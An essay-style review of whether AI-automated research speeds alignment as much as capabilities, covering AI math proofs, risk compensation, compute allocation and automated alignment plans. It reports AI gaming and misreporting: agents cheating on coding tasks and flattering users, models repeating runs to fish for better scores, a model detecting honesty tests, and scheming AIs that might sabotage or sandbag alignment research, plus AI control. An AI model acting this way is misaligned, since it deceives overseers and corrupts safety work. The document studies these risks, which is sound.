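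Mathematics now provides evidence that this can happen. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, looked like an ideal example of serial work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In August, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, had produced a related result but could not resolve the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that a solution was no closer than a week earlier.

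On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his timeline of the advances behind it, which covers less than six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

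This was one of many such results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it gave its model. The results took an average of about three hours of computation each, and only 21% were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by a clever search. Some of the results build on others. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

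These results make it hard to treat the pace of past human discovery as a limit on AI. They also weaken the argument from generations, since a company can train a new model much faster than a university can train a new mathematician. But a new model trained on the old literature could still inherit its mistaken concepts.

### How far mathematics resembles alignment

A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Alignment researchers have no agreed statement of their problem and no program that could certify a solution. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. The proofs may therefore be better evidence of how fast capabilities research can go than of how fast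 alignment research can. Williams raises the possibility that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

Much of the conceptual work behind an open conjecture is also done before anyone tries to prove it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his own best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. In alignment, getting the preliminaries right may be most of the work. The Riemann proof offers mixed evidence on whether AI can do it. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work toward a situation that resembled that setting. Claude then got ahead of him, and some of its suggestions were original enough to leave him in awe. Claude's contribution went beyond routine calculation, but a person had first pointed it in a promising direction.

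Once a problem has an answer, people still have to understand it or find some other reason to trust it. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that large numbers of unreadable proofs will exhaust limited human attention, and that solving a problem without understanding it produces little of value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also think a proof should give people insight. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is far more enthusiastic about the results, but expects many of their uses to come only once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

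In mathematics, the complaint that nobody understands a result is partly about the purpose of the subject, because a theorem checked by computer is true whether or not anybody understands it. The complaint is more serious in alignment. If an AI proposes an alignment method that nobody understands and no program can check, developers have to trust the AI that proposed it, even though they were trying to find out whether they can trust such systems.

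Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is more hopeful. Claude worked on an extremely hard problem for weeks with little supervision, apparently without giving up or cheating. Snider thinks the same persistence could help researchers learn what each of the billions of features inside a large model does. That would be valuable, but it is mostly work that Soares already thought could be done in parallel. A commenter replied that lasting alignment may be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or may not exist.

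AI can probably shorten serial alignment work a great deal, but by less than its raw speed suggests. Suppose AI does four-fifths of a 25-year chain of research ten times as fast, while the remaining fifth depends on people choosing the questions and judging the answers at their usual pace. The AI's share shrinks from 20 years to two, but the human share still takes five, so the chain takes seven years. That is far less than 25, but still too long if the same AI systems bring the arrival date to within five years.

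## How alignment research can bring dangerous AI closer

Alignment research can bring dangerous AI closer in three ways. First, some techniques make a model both safer and more capable. Second, people pay more for a model that does what they ask, and the company can spend that money on building stronger models. Third, developers who feel safer may release models sooner or build more powerful ones than they otherwise would.

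A single project can have all of these effects, but they have different remedies. Keeping a technique secret stops rivals from copying it, yet the company that invented it can still use it to sell a better product. Merely believing that a method works can make a developer less cautious, even if the method doesn't improve the model's abilities or sales.

### When the gain is worth the lost time

Suppose a project brings a working alignment method forward by x months and dangerous AI forward by y months. Alignment then gains x − y months on capabilities. Let each month of that gain be worth v, and let each month of lost calendar time cost w, because people have less time to prepare laws and institutions. The project does good on balance when

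v(x − y) > wy

which is the same as:

x/y > 1 + w/v

A project with x = 6 and y = 2 has an x/y of 3. If losing a month does as much harm as gaining a month does good, x/y only has to exceed 2, and the project helps. If losing a month does three times as much harm, x/y has to exceed 4, and the project does net harm even though alignment has gained four months on capabilities.

In the earlier example with an uncertain arrival date, the possible dates were spread evenly over ten years, so gaining or losing a month changed the chance of being ready by about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose either alignment or governance will decide the outcome, but nobody knows which. Then w/v is the odds that governance will decide it. At even odds, the project raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 0.8 points. If governance is three times as likely to be decisive, the project lowers that chance by about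 0.4 points.

People who do mixed research often defend it by saying that it produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. By this rule, that ratio is enough only if w is smaller than v and both kinds of progress are measured in months. In Soares's toy model, a project that completed all the parallel work and none of the serial work would have an x of zero.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI should demand much stronger evidence than usual before speeding up AGI for the sake of alignment. It also warns that a small push early on an exponential curve has large effects later. Commenters replied that such a push greatly changes how capable AI is at a later date, but not when it reaches a given level. If capabilities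 double every year, a discovery that raises them by 10% brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether somebody makes it now or in five years. It brings them forward by more only if it also raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting investors.

### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main historical case because it began as alignment research and ended up in nearly every chatbot. It helped attract investors. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his work on it at OpenAI, which he joined in 2017. Before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with costly human judgments was impractical.

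Christiano argues that researchers can't do much about the harder problems of alignment until the basic solutions are in use. Few people would care about the hidden flaws of human feedback if nobody had tried it, and researchers learn more from a working system than from arguments about an imaginary one. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach the right answer, use the same techniques.

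Christiano also thinks the harm was small. Alignment researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and companies would have discovered human feedback eventually. His "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Avoiding human feedback might not have delayed powerful AI much, because people would have underestimated language models for longer, then rushed to invest once they noticed their mistake. He compares a strategy of keeping AI unhelpful to opposing improvements in the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and voters will turn against them.

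Christiano wrote this shortly after ChatGPT came out. One critic thought human feedback was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as $10 billion of new investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to a convenient chat window and to improvements in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed. He expected that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well as human feedback.

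The evidence on this point was mixed. OpenAI had released one model trained on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later one trained with full reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the later model, though the two may also have differed in their training data. The critic argued that without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company gets a product too badly behaved to be viable, citing Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without this method was an outsider's guess.

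Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic guessed that this money would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as average AI spending, which would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten.

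Suppose the true figure was ten weeks and human feedback was entirely responsible. To be worthwhile, human feedback had to bring alignment forward by more than 20 weeks if w equals v, or by more than 40 if w is three times v. A gain of that size is easy to believe if human feedback was a necessary step toward methods that will work on dangerous AI. If it contributes nothing to those methods, x is zero, and human feedback was not worthwhile even if the true figure was only Christiano's few days. The dispute over whether practical methods contribute to ones that will work on dangerous AI therefore matters more than the dispute over ChatGPT.

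Christiano adds that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk. This is reasonable for work that starts only when people become alarmed, since the alarm also comes a week earlier. The argument doesn't apply to a government whose preparations will take a fixed number of years from now.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on human feedback either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Under the break-even rule, if others would have done the work a year later, x and y are both smaller, but their ratio need not change.

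Christiano doesn't treat every improvement in human feedback as good. He wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers in areas where people can't easily check them.

### Interpretability and the decision to publish

Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce its behavior. Their tools might reveal that a model is planning to deceive its users, but they could also show developers why a model fails at a task, which helps them build a better one. Interpretability may also make developers more cautious, because a company that found a hidden goal in its model would have a strong reason to stop.

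Studying a model doesn't improve it, so much of the spillover depends on who reads the results. Suppose a team could share a finding privately with other alignment researchers, which would bring alignment forward by three months and dangerous AI by half a month. Publishing it would raise these figures to five months and two months, respectively. If w equals v, the published finding passes the break-even rule, with a ratio of 2.5. But publishing adds only two months of alignment progress and a month and a half of capabilities progress, a ratio of about 1.3, which fails the rule. The team should therefore keep the finding private, even though the research was worth doing.

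Conjecture uses chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, to illustrate the effect of not publicizing a technique. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread, and developers then trained their models to do it. Conjecture thinks the delay slowed progress drastically, though a commenter asked what the evidence for that was. Secrecy can also hinder alignment, because outsiders can't check an unpublished method for mistakes and a rival company can't use it on a dangerous system of its own.

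Interpretability researchers also need capable models to study. Features are hard to make sense of in a small network trained on handwritten digits but mostly interpretable in a large network trained on varied photographs. Some researchers see this as a reason to build more advanced models, but they could also study models that other people have built.

### Judging research by the balance of safety and capabilities

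*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes measuring how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general abilities, as measured by standard tests such as image classification accuracy or Atari scores. This comparison doesn't require estimating dates. The paper calls the improvement in general abilities a "capabilities externality". It says safety research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and advises more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

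Their worked example is anomaly detection, which helps a model notice that an input is unlike anything in its training data. More accurate models tend to be better at this, so a researcher who improves anomaly detection by making the model more accurate has only achieved what ordinary progress would have brought anyway. Other methods improve anomaly detection and leave accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers can make progress on safety alone.

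By this standard, much work on human preferences looks doubtful. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to write the summaries and code that people like can amount to making it smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about more lasting values, such as friendship and knowledge. Within truthfulness, they argue that safety researchers should leave aside accuracy, since improving it advances capabilities, and concentrate on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

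The cautious version of the test fits the break-even rule well, because any real gain for alignment is worth having if y is close to zero. A project can pass the looser version and still fail the rule, because it may improve the balance but use up too much calendar time. Even the cautious version detects only shared techniques, and only if benchmarks can distinguish safety from general ability. A method that adds nothing to a model's test scores might still double the model's sales or lead its developer to release it early.

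A common reply is that nearly all useful work advances both alignment and capabilities. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* points out that a company selling a question-answering system wants accurate answers rather than impressive nonsense, so its capabilities researchers already have a reason to find and stop deception. As models improve, alignment and capabilities research may converge. The most relevant alignment experiments may also be the hardest to separate from capabilities research. Christiano wants researchers to create harmless laboratory examples of models that turn against their overseers, but a critic objected that a realistic example would need many of the same abilities as a dangerous system.

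Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to develop any that are needed. This is persuasive for a researcher choosing among many projects, but less so if the problems that can be studied without advancing capabilities aren't the ones that will matter.

A comment on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* suggests worrying more about abilities that would help an AI take over but that no company is trying to develop, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. AI companies are already trying so hard to improve general abilities that a little help from alignment researchers makes hardly any difference. But an alignment team that trained a model to find flaws in safeguards might have a large effect, which image classification scores wouldn't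 reveal.

### Safer methods and bolder developers

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely canceled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. Training models on human feedback may have had a similar effect by making AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the logic with a single developer. Other people first do an amount S of safety research, and the developer then chooses a level of capability C. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe, and the probability of survival is

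P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers this probability and more safety research raises it. The developer counts the catastrophe as zero and survival as C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximize

(C + k)e^(−C/S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k. If S is no larger than k, the developer builds nothing and everyone survives. Otherwise the probability of survival is

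P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If the developer considers life without AI exactly as bad as the catastrophe (k is zero), the chance of survival is always about 37%, however much safety research people do, because the developer responds to every improvement in safety by building something more powerful. If the developer considers life without AI better than the catastrophe (k is positive), which Trammell thinks is more typical, more safety research makes survival less likely, because it leads a developer that would have built nothing to risk building AI. Safety research makes survival more likely only if the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

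This result assumes that more capability is always worth more. The table compares that assumption, for k = 1, with a case in which capability above 3 adds no value.

| Safety research (S) | Capability with no limit | Survival | Capability with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

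When there is a limit, safety research first makes survival less likely and then more likely. Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

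When S rises from 2 to 4 in this model, the expected value of the developer's choice rises from about 1.2 to 1.9, even though survival becomes less likely. The developer therefore isn't making a mistake, but people who share the danger and receive little of the benefit are worse off.

A developer that underestimates the risk does more damage. Suppose S is 2 but the developer believes safety research is twice as effective as it is. It then chooses a capability of 3 instead of 1, and the probability of survival falls from 61% to 22%. In the formula, a developer with twice as much safety research can build something twice as capable at the same risk. But research that mainly protects the moderately capable systems companies were going to release anyway would give companies less reason to build more capable ones.

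One commenter doubted that any of this applied to AI, arguing that if developers are already going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, and safety research just makes them safer. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought this could well change, and to some extent it has. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a registration statement in which Anthropic reports postponing some releases and restricting early access to others while its safety measures caught up. Better safety measures would presumably shorten such delays. If alignment arrives a month earlier and the company releases its dangerous system a month earlier as a result, x equals y, and the project fails the break-even rule whenever calendar time has any value.

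Competition can strengthen the effect. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore a model in which companies accept more risk to outperform their rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a safety breakthrough everyone adopts can leave deployed systems as risky as before. Such a breakthrough helps most when companies care so little about safety that they have already pushed performance as far as is practical. In this model, safety research raises total risk only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice. Trammell's more alarming result also depends on a particular formula, so it seems safer to expect the benefits of safety research to be partly or fully offset than to expect the research to raise total risk.

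Other work on races gives conflicting hints about how strongly developers respond to risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Alignment research that made AI somewhat safer could then lead companies that had held back to start racing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a country that has fallen behind a moderately hostile rival won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which varied the risk participants faced, points to their position in the race as the cause of unsafe choices. If that is also true of AI companies, making AI safer may change their behavior less than the models predict.

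Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. A company that follows a fixed rule, such as a legal limit on capability, can't respond to better safety research by exceeding that limit.

### Where the computing power comes from

Alignment research can also delay dangerous AI if it takes computing power from capabilities research. Gan models a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from automating coding to building AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The computing shares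 are Gan's own assumptions. The results show what follows from these inputs and are not forecasts.

A regulator that wants more safety research could draw the computing power from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but each percentage point taken from capabilities research delays the end of the 18 months by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, although the developer also spends longer running each risky model. In Gan's main case, a point taken from capabilities research still reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers.

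Slowing capabilities research can also be worse for customers than giving up some of their computing power now, because they have to wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research will release when it is finished. Giving up computing power now is better for them if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once the research is finished, while below that share slowing the research is better.

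That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities research already takes more than 64% of computing power, slowing it sacrifices less, however much computing power customers could use later. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes that the computing power for extra safety research should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

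In Gan's main case, the timing of safety research matters more than where its computing power comes from. Raising safety research to a steady 14.8% of all computing power, at customers' expense, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting at more than a third and returning to 5% by the halfway point lowers it to 51%, for the same total loss to customers. The early start works better because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. Also allowing cuts to capabilities research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

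Gan also tests the effect of spillover from safety research by counting a fifth of its computing power as a contribution to capabilities research. With safety research at 14.5% of computing power, capabilities research becomes about 2% faster, and the chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%. Not knowing about the spillover does more harm, because faster progress would also benefit customers, and a regulator who knew about the spillover could ask them for more computing power and lower the chance of catastrophe by another 5.4 points.

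This small direct effect covers only shared techniques. In the model, the total supply of computing power is fixed in advance, so revenue from a better product can't buy more of it. The developer has no goals of its own that might lead it to relax, and the model includes no laws or institutions that faster progress could outpace. A regulator would still have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and companies keep few of the records needed to do that. Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6% of its research computing power relies on best-effort labels from a single week.

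## When AI does the research: does alignment speed up as much as capabilities?

AI companies now use AI agents for both alignment and capabilities research. The agents can't yet take over every part of either job, and the parts left to people limit how much faster the whole can go. If agents do a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest continues at its old pace, the whole speeds up by a factor of

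1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI agents work ten times as fast as people. If capabilities researchers can hand them 90% of their work, capabilities research becomes 5.3 times as fast. If alignment researchers can hand them only 60%, alignment research becomes 2.2 times as fast. Alignment research's speed relative to capabilities research falls to about 41% of what it was, even though the agents are equally fast in both fields.

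In the earlier example, alignment needed 12 years, dangerous AI was 10 years away and governance needed 9. With these speed-ups, dangerous AI arrives in 1.9 years and alignment is ready in 5.5, so alignment is 3.6 years late instead of two. Governance still needs 9 years, so it is about seven years late.

Faster agents widen the gap. If agents did their work instantly, capabilities research would be ten times as fast but alignment research only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still do two-fifths of the alignment work. In the original case, alignment researchers would have to hand over about 94% of their work to agents to be ready before dangerous AI arrives.

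Agents may also be unable to shorten the time researchers spend waiting for computers. Suppose capabilities researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs, so that agents can speed up only 45% of the total. Capabilities research then becomes 1.7 times as fast. If alignment research still becomes 2.2 times as fast, it finishes in 5.5 years, about five months before dangerous AI arrives. Alignment research could therefore speed up more than capabilities research if limited computing power slows capabilities more than limited good judgment slows alignment. OpenAI expects both kinds of limit to matter, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and computing power may become a tighter constraint.

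### The plan to automate alignment

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for automating alignment research. He wants developers to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as one. So if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would probably solve the problem faster. The plan might work even if people could never have aligned a superintelligence by themselves.

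Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of taking over would be capable of expert alignment research, since it would eventually have to solve alignment for its own purposes. So somebody will probably have an AI capable of this research before losing control. The difficulty is getting it to do the research well and honestly.

How hard it is to automate alignment research depends on how people judge the work. Some of it has a numerical target, such as making a model lie less often on a test. Some resembles ordinary experimental science, where researchers disagree about what a result means but can run another experiment to find out. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating both kinds, because people have a good record of judging such work. He worries more about conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for, where people can do little more than think and argue.

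His answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to make the conceptual work easier to check. AI researchers could test thousands of ways to help people judge difficult arguments. They could also study the inside of a model for signs that it is trying to mislead its users. People could inspect the work as it came out and intervene when they found a problem, without having to approve each step.

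The plan becomes more dangerous if the AIs doing the research are scheming, or secretly working toward their own goals. They might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith sees three ways to avoid this. The earliest capable systems might not scheme, or developers might use systems that do short tasks without long-term goals, or use untrusted systems only for work that people can check thoroughly. He finds the last option frightening and thinks it should be used only until the research makes it possible to rule out scheming.

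He thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could fail for ordinary reasons. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples to train AI on. Companies may not provide enough staff or computing power, and there may not be enough time to finish the research.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. These forecasts assume that a lack of intelligence holds alignment research back, so the research will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. The paper argues instead that the main barriers are structural, and that automated alignment depends on building up institutions able to do it.

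Fitting 12 years of work into one year requires a twelvefold speed-up. By the speed-up formula, people could then do at most a twelfth of the work at their usual pace, even if agents did the rest instantly. For a six-month period, the limit is one twenty-fourth. If a company took two months to arrange secure access to a new model for its safety team, a third of those six months would be gone before the team started. More intelligent AI might not shorten that delay, but the company could avoid it by arranging access beforehand.

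### Why capabilities may gain more

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capabilities much more than alignment. An AI can usually pass a hard coding test only if it can write the code, so researchers have a reliable score to improve. On one such test, SWE-bench Verified, the best public model solved about 20% of the problems in 2024, and several solved more than 85% by early 2026.

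A model can pass an honesty test by detecting that it is being tested. Researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found signs of such detection in 29% of test transcripts, although the model's output referred to being tested in only about 1%. Alignment also raises questions that capabilities researchers don't have to answer, such as what an AI should do when the people it works for give it conflicting instructions.

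AI agents could also produce more research than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day. They would have to rely on AI summaries that kept only about one part in 10,000. To trust the summaries, they would need an aligned AI to write them, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to provide.

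*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if none of the agents are scheming. Under this plan, each generation of agents would gather evidence that the next is safe, and the next would then join the research. Someone would have to combine all this evidence into a single judgment about whether to go ahead. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

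The mistakes may also be related, because agents built from the same model share many of its blind spots. Suppose ten safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All ten would miss it once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they all had the same flaw. Later experiments expose this kind of error in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover it only after releasing a dangerous system.

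Checking for such errors takes human time, which lowers p in the formula. Skipping the checks would make alignment research look faster without making its conclusions more trustworthy.

Carlsmith points out that capabilities researchers have some of the same problems. AI agents cheat on coding tasks and tell people what they want to hear, which makes the agents worse at building AI too. Companies will want to fix this for their own research and for customers in fields such as biology. But he concedes that the fixes might come too late or not work for conceptual questions about alignment.

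When Lermen presented the argument as a talk in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, two members of the audience raised other objections. One said that AI help might make a bigger difference to alignment researchers because there are far fewer of them than capabilities researchers. If a company had 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, giving each group 1,000 equally productive AI workers would make the alignment group 11 times as large but only double the capabilities group.

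Lermen replied that companies would probably give most of the computing power to capabilities, because that is more profitable and helps them keep up with competitors. At this company, the alignment workforce would grow by a larger factor than the capabilities workforce only if it received more than one-eleventh of the AI workers. The company could choose to do this, so this part of the asymmetry isn't inevitable.

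The other questioner suggested that some basic alignment problems have seen little progress because few people are good enough at mathematics, and that AI might suddenly make them much easier. Lermen thought this possible but unlikely, because researchers disagree about what alignment even is. The AI proofs of late 2026 strengthen the questioner's case, but only for problems that someone has already stated mathematically.

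### A forecast for ten areas of research

The most detailed comparison of the two fields is *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a January 2026 forecast of which areas of AI research will be the first to go ten times as fast as they do today. Its author, along with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for work that should be easier to speed up. In the final ratings, the author's scores had five-eighths of the weight and the average of the AI scores had the rest.

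| Area | Aim | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Build software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | Get the same performance from less computation | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Produce and select better training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Improve a model after its initial training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
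| Dangerous capability tests | Find out whether a model could do serious harm | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Work out which computations produce a model's behavior | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Improve how a model learns in its initial training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Help people judge AI work they couldn't check alone | Safety | 4.76 |
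| Alignment theory | Work out what alignment requires | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Averaging the ratings by factor shows where the difference comes from:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Plenty of data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
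| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labor rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Little risk that a scheming AI would sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Commercial incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |

The feedback factor gives capabilities an advantage, and the computing power factor gives safety one almost as large. Without the feedback factor, the averages would be nearly equal, at 6.02 for capabilities and 5.94 for safety. If the weight on computing power were doubled, capabilities would still be slightly ahead, but a little more weight would put safety ahead. Capabilities would also still be ahead without the sabotage risk factor, so that factor matters less than you might expect from its lopsided ratings.

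The forecast took about a week and comes with a request to take its conclusions lightly. The scores show which areas seem easier to speed up, but not by how much. They also leave out how easily people can divide up the work and where humans would remain a bottleneck. A large improvement in AI might speed up every area almost at once, which would make their order matter less.

One commenter thought the forecast underestimated a difficulty for capabilities research. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, developers have to give it longer tasks to find out whether a new version is better, which slows each experiment. Many alignment experiments might still take minutes or hours. Developers could look for quick tests that predict performance on long tasks, but those may be less accurate. If the commenter is right, capabilities research will lose some of its advantage in feedback over alignment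 research as AI improves.

### What research agents have achieved

OpenAI's agents are getting better at completing research tasks without human help, according to company estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, their estimated success rate doubled to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

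Success also depended on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which is useful in both alignment and capabilities research. They did much worse at writing the code that runs trained models, so engineering for capabilities can also be hard to automate. The figures group tasks by length and type, so they don't show what share of either field's work agents could take over.

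In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will also work on alignment, but says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Both optimists and skeptics often expected choosing ideas to be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two said the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews.

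Epoch AI tested the whole process in an experiment on capabilities research, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Human researchers had recently introduced such a method, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but the models had never seen their paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

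Neither matched the human method. The best entry, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from lucky reruns. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

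Knowing the human method helped less than one might expect. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorized it. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several bad results. Neither did as well as the original paper, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Carrying out an idea well was therefore a bottleneck too. This was a single problem, and stronger models have appeared since, so the results show how uneven agents were in 2026 but not where future agents will get stuck.

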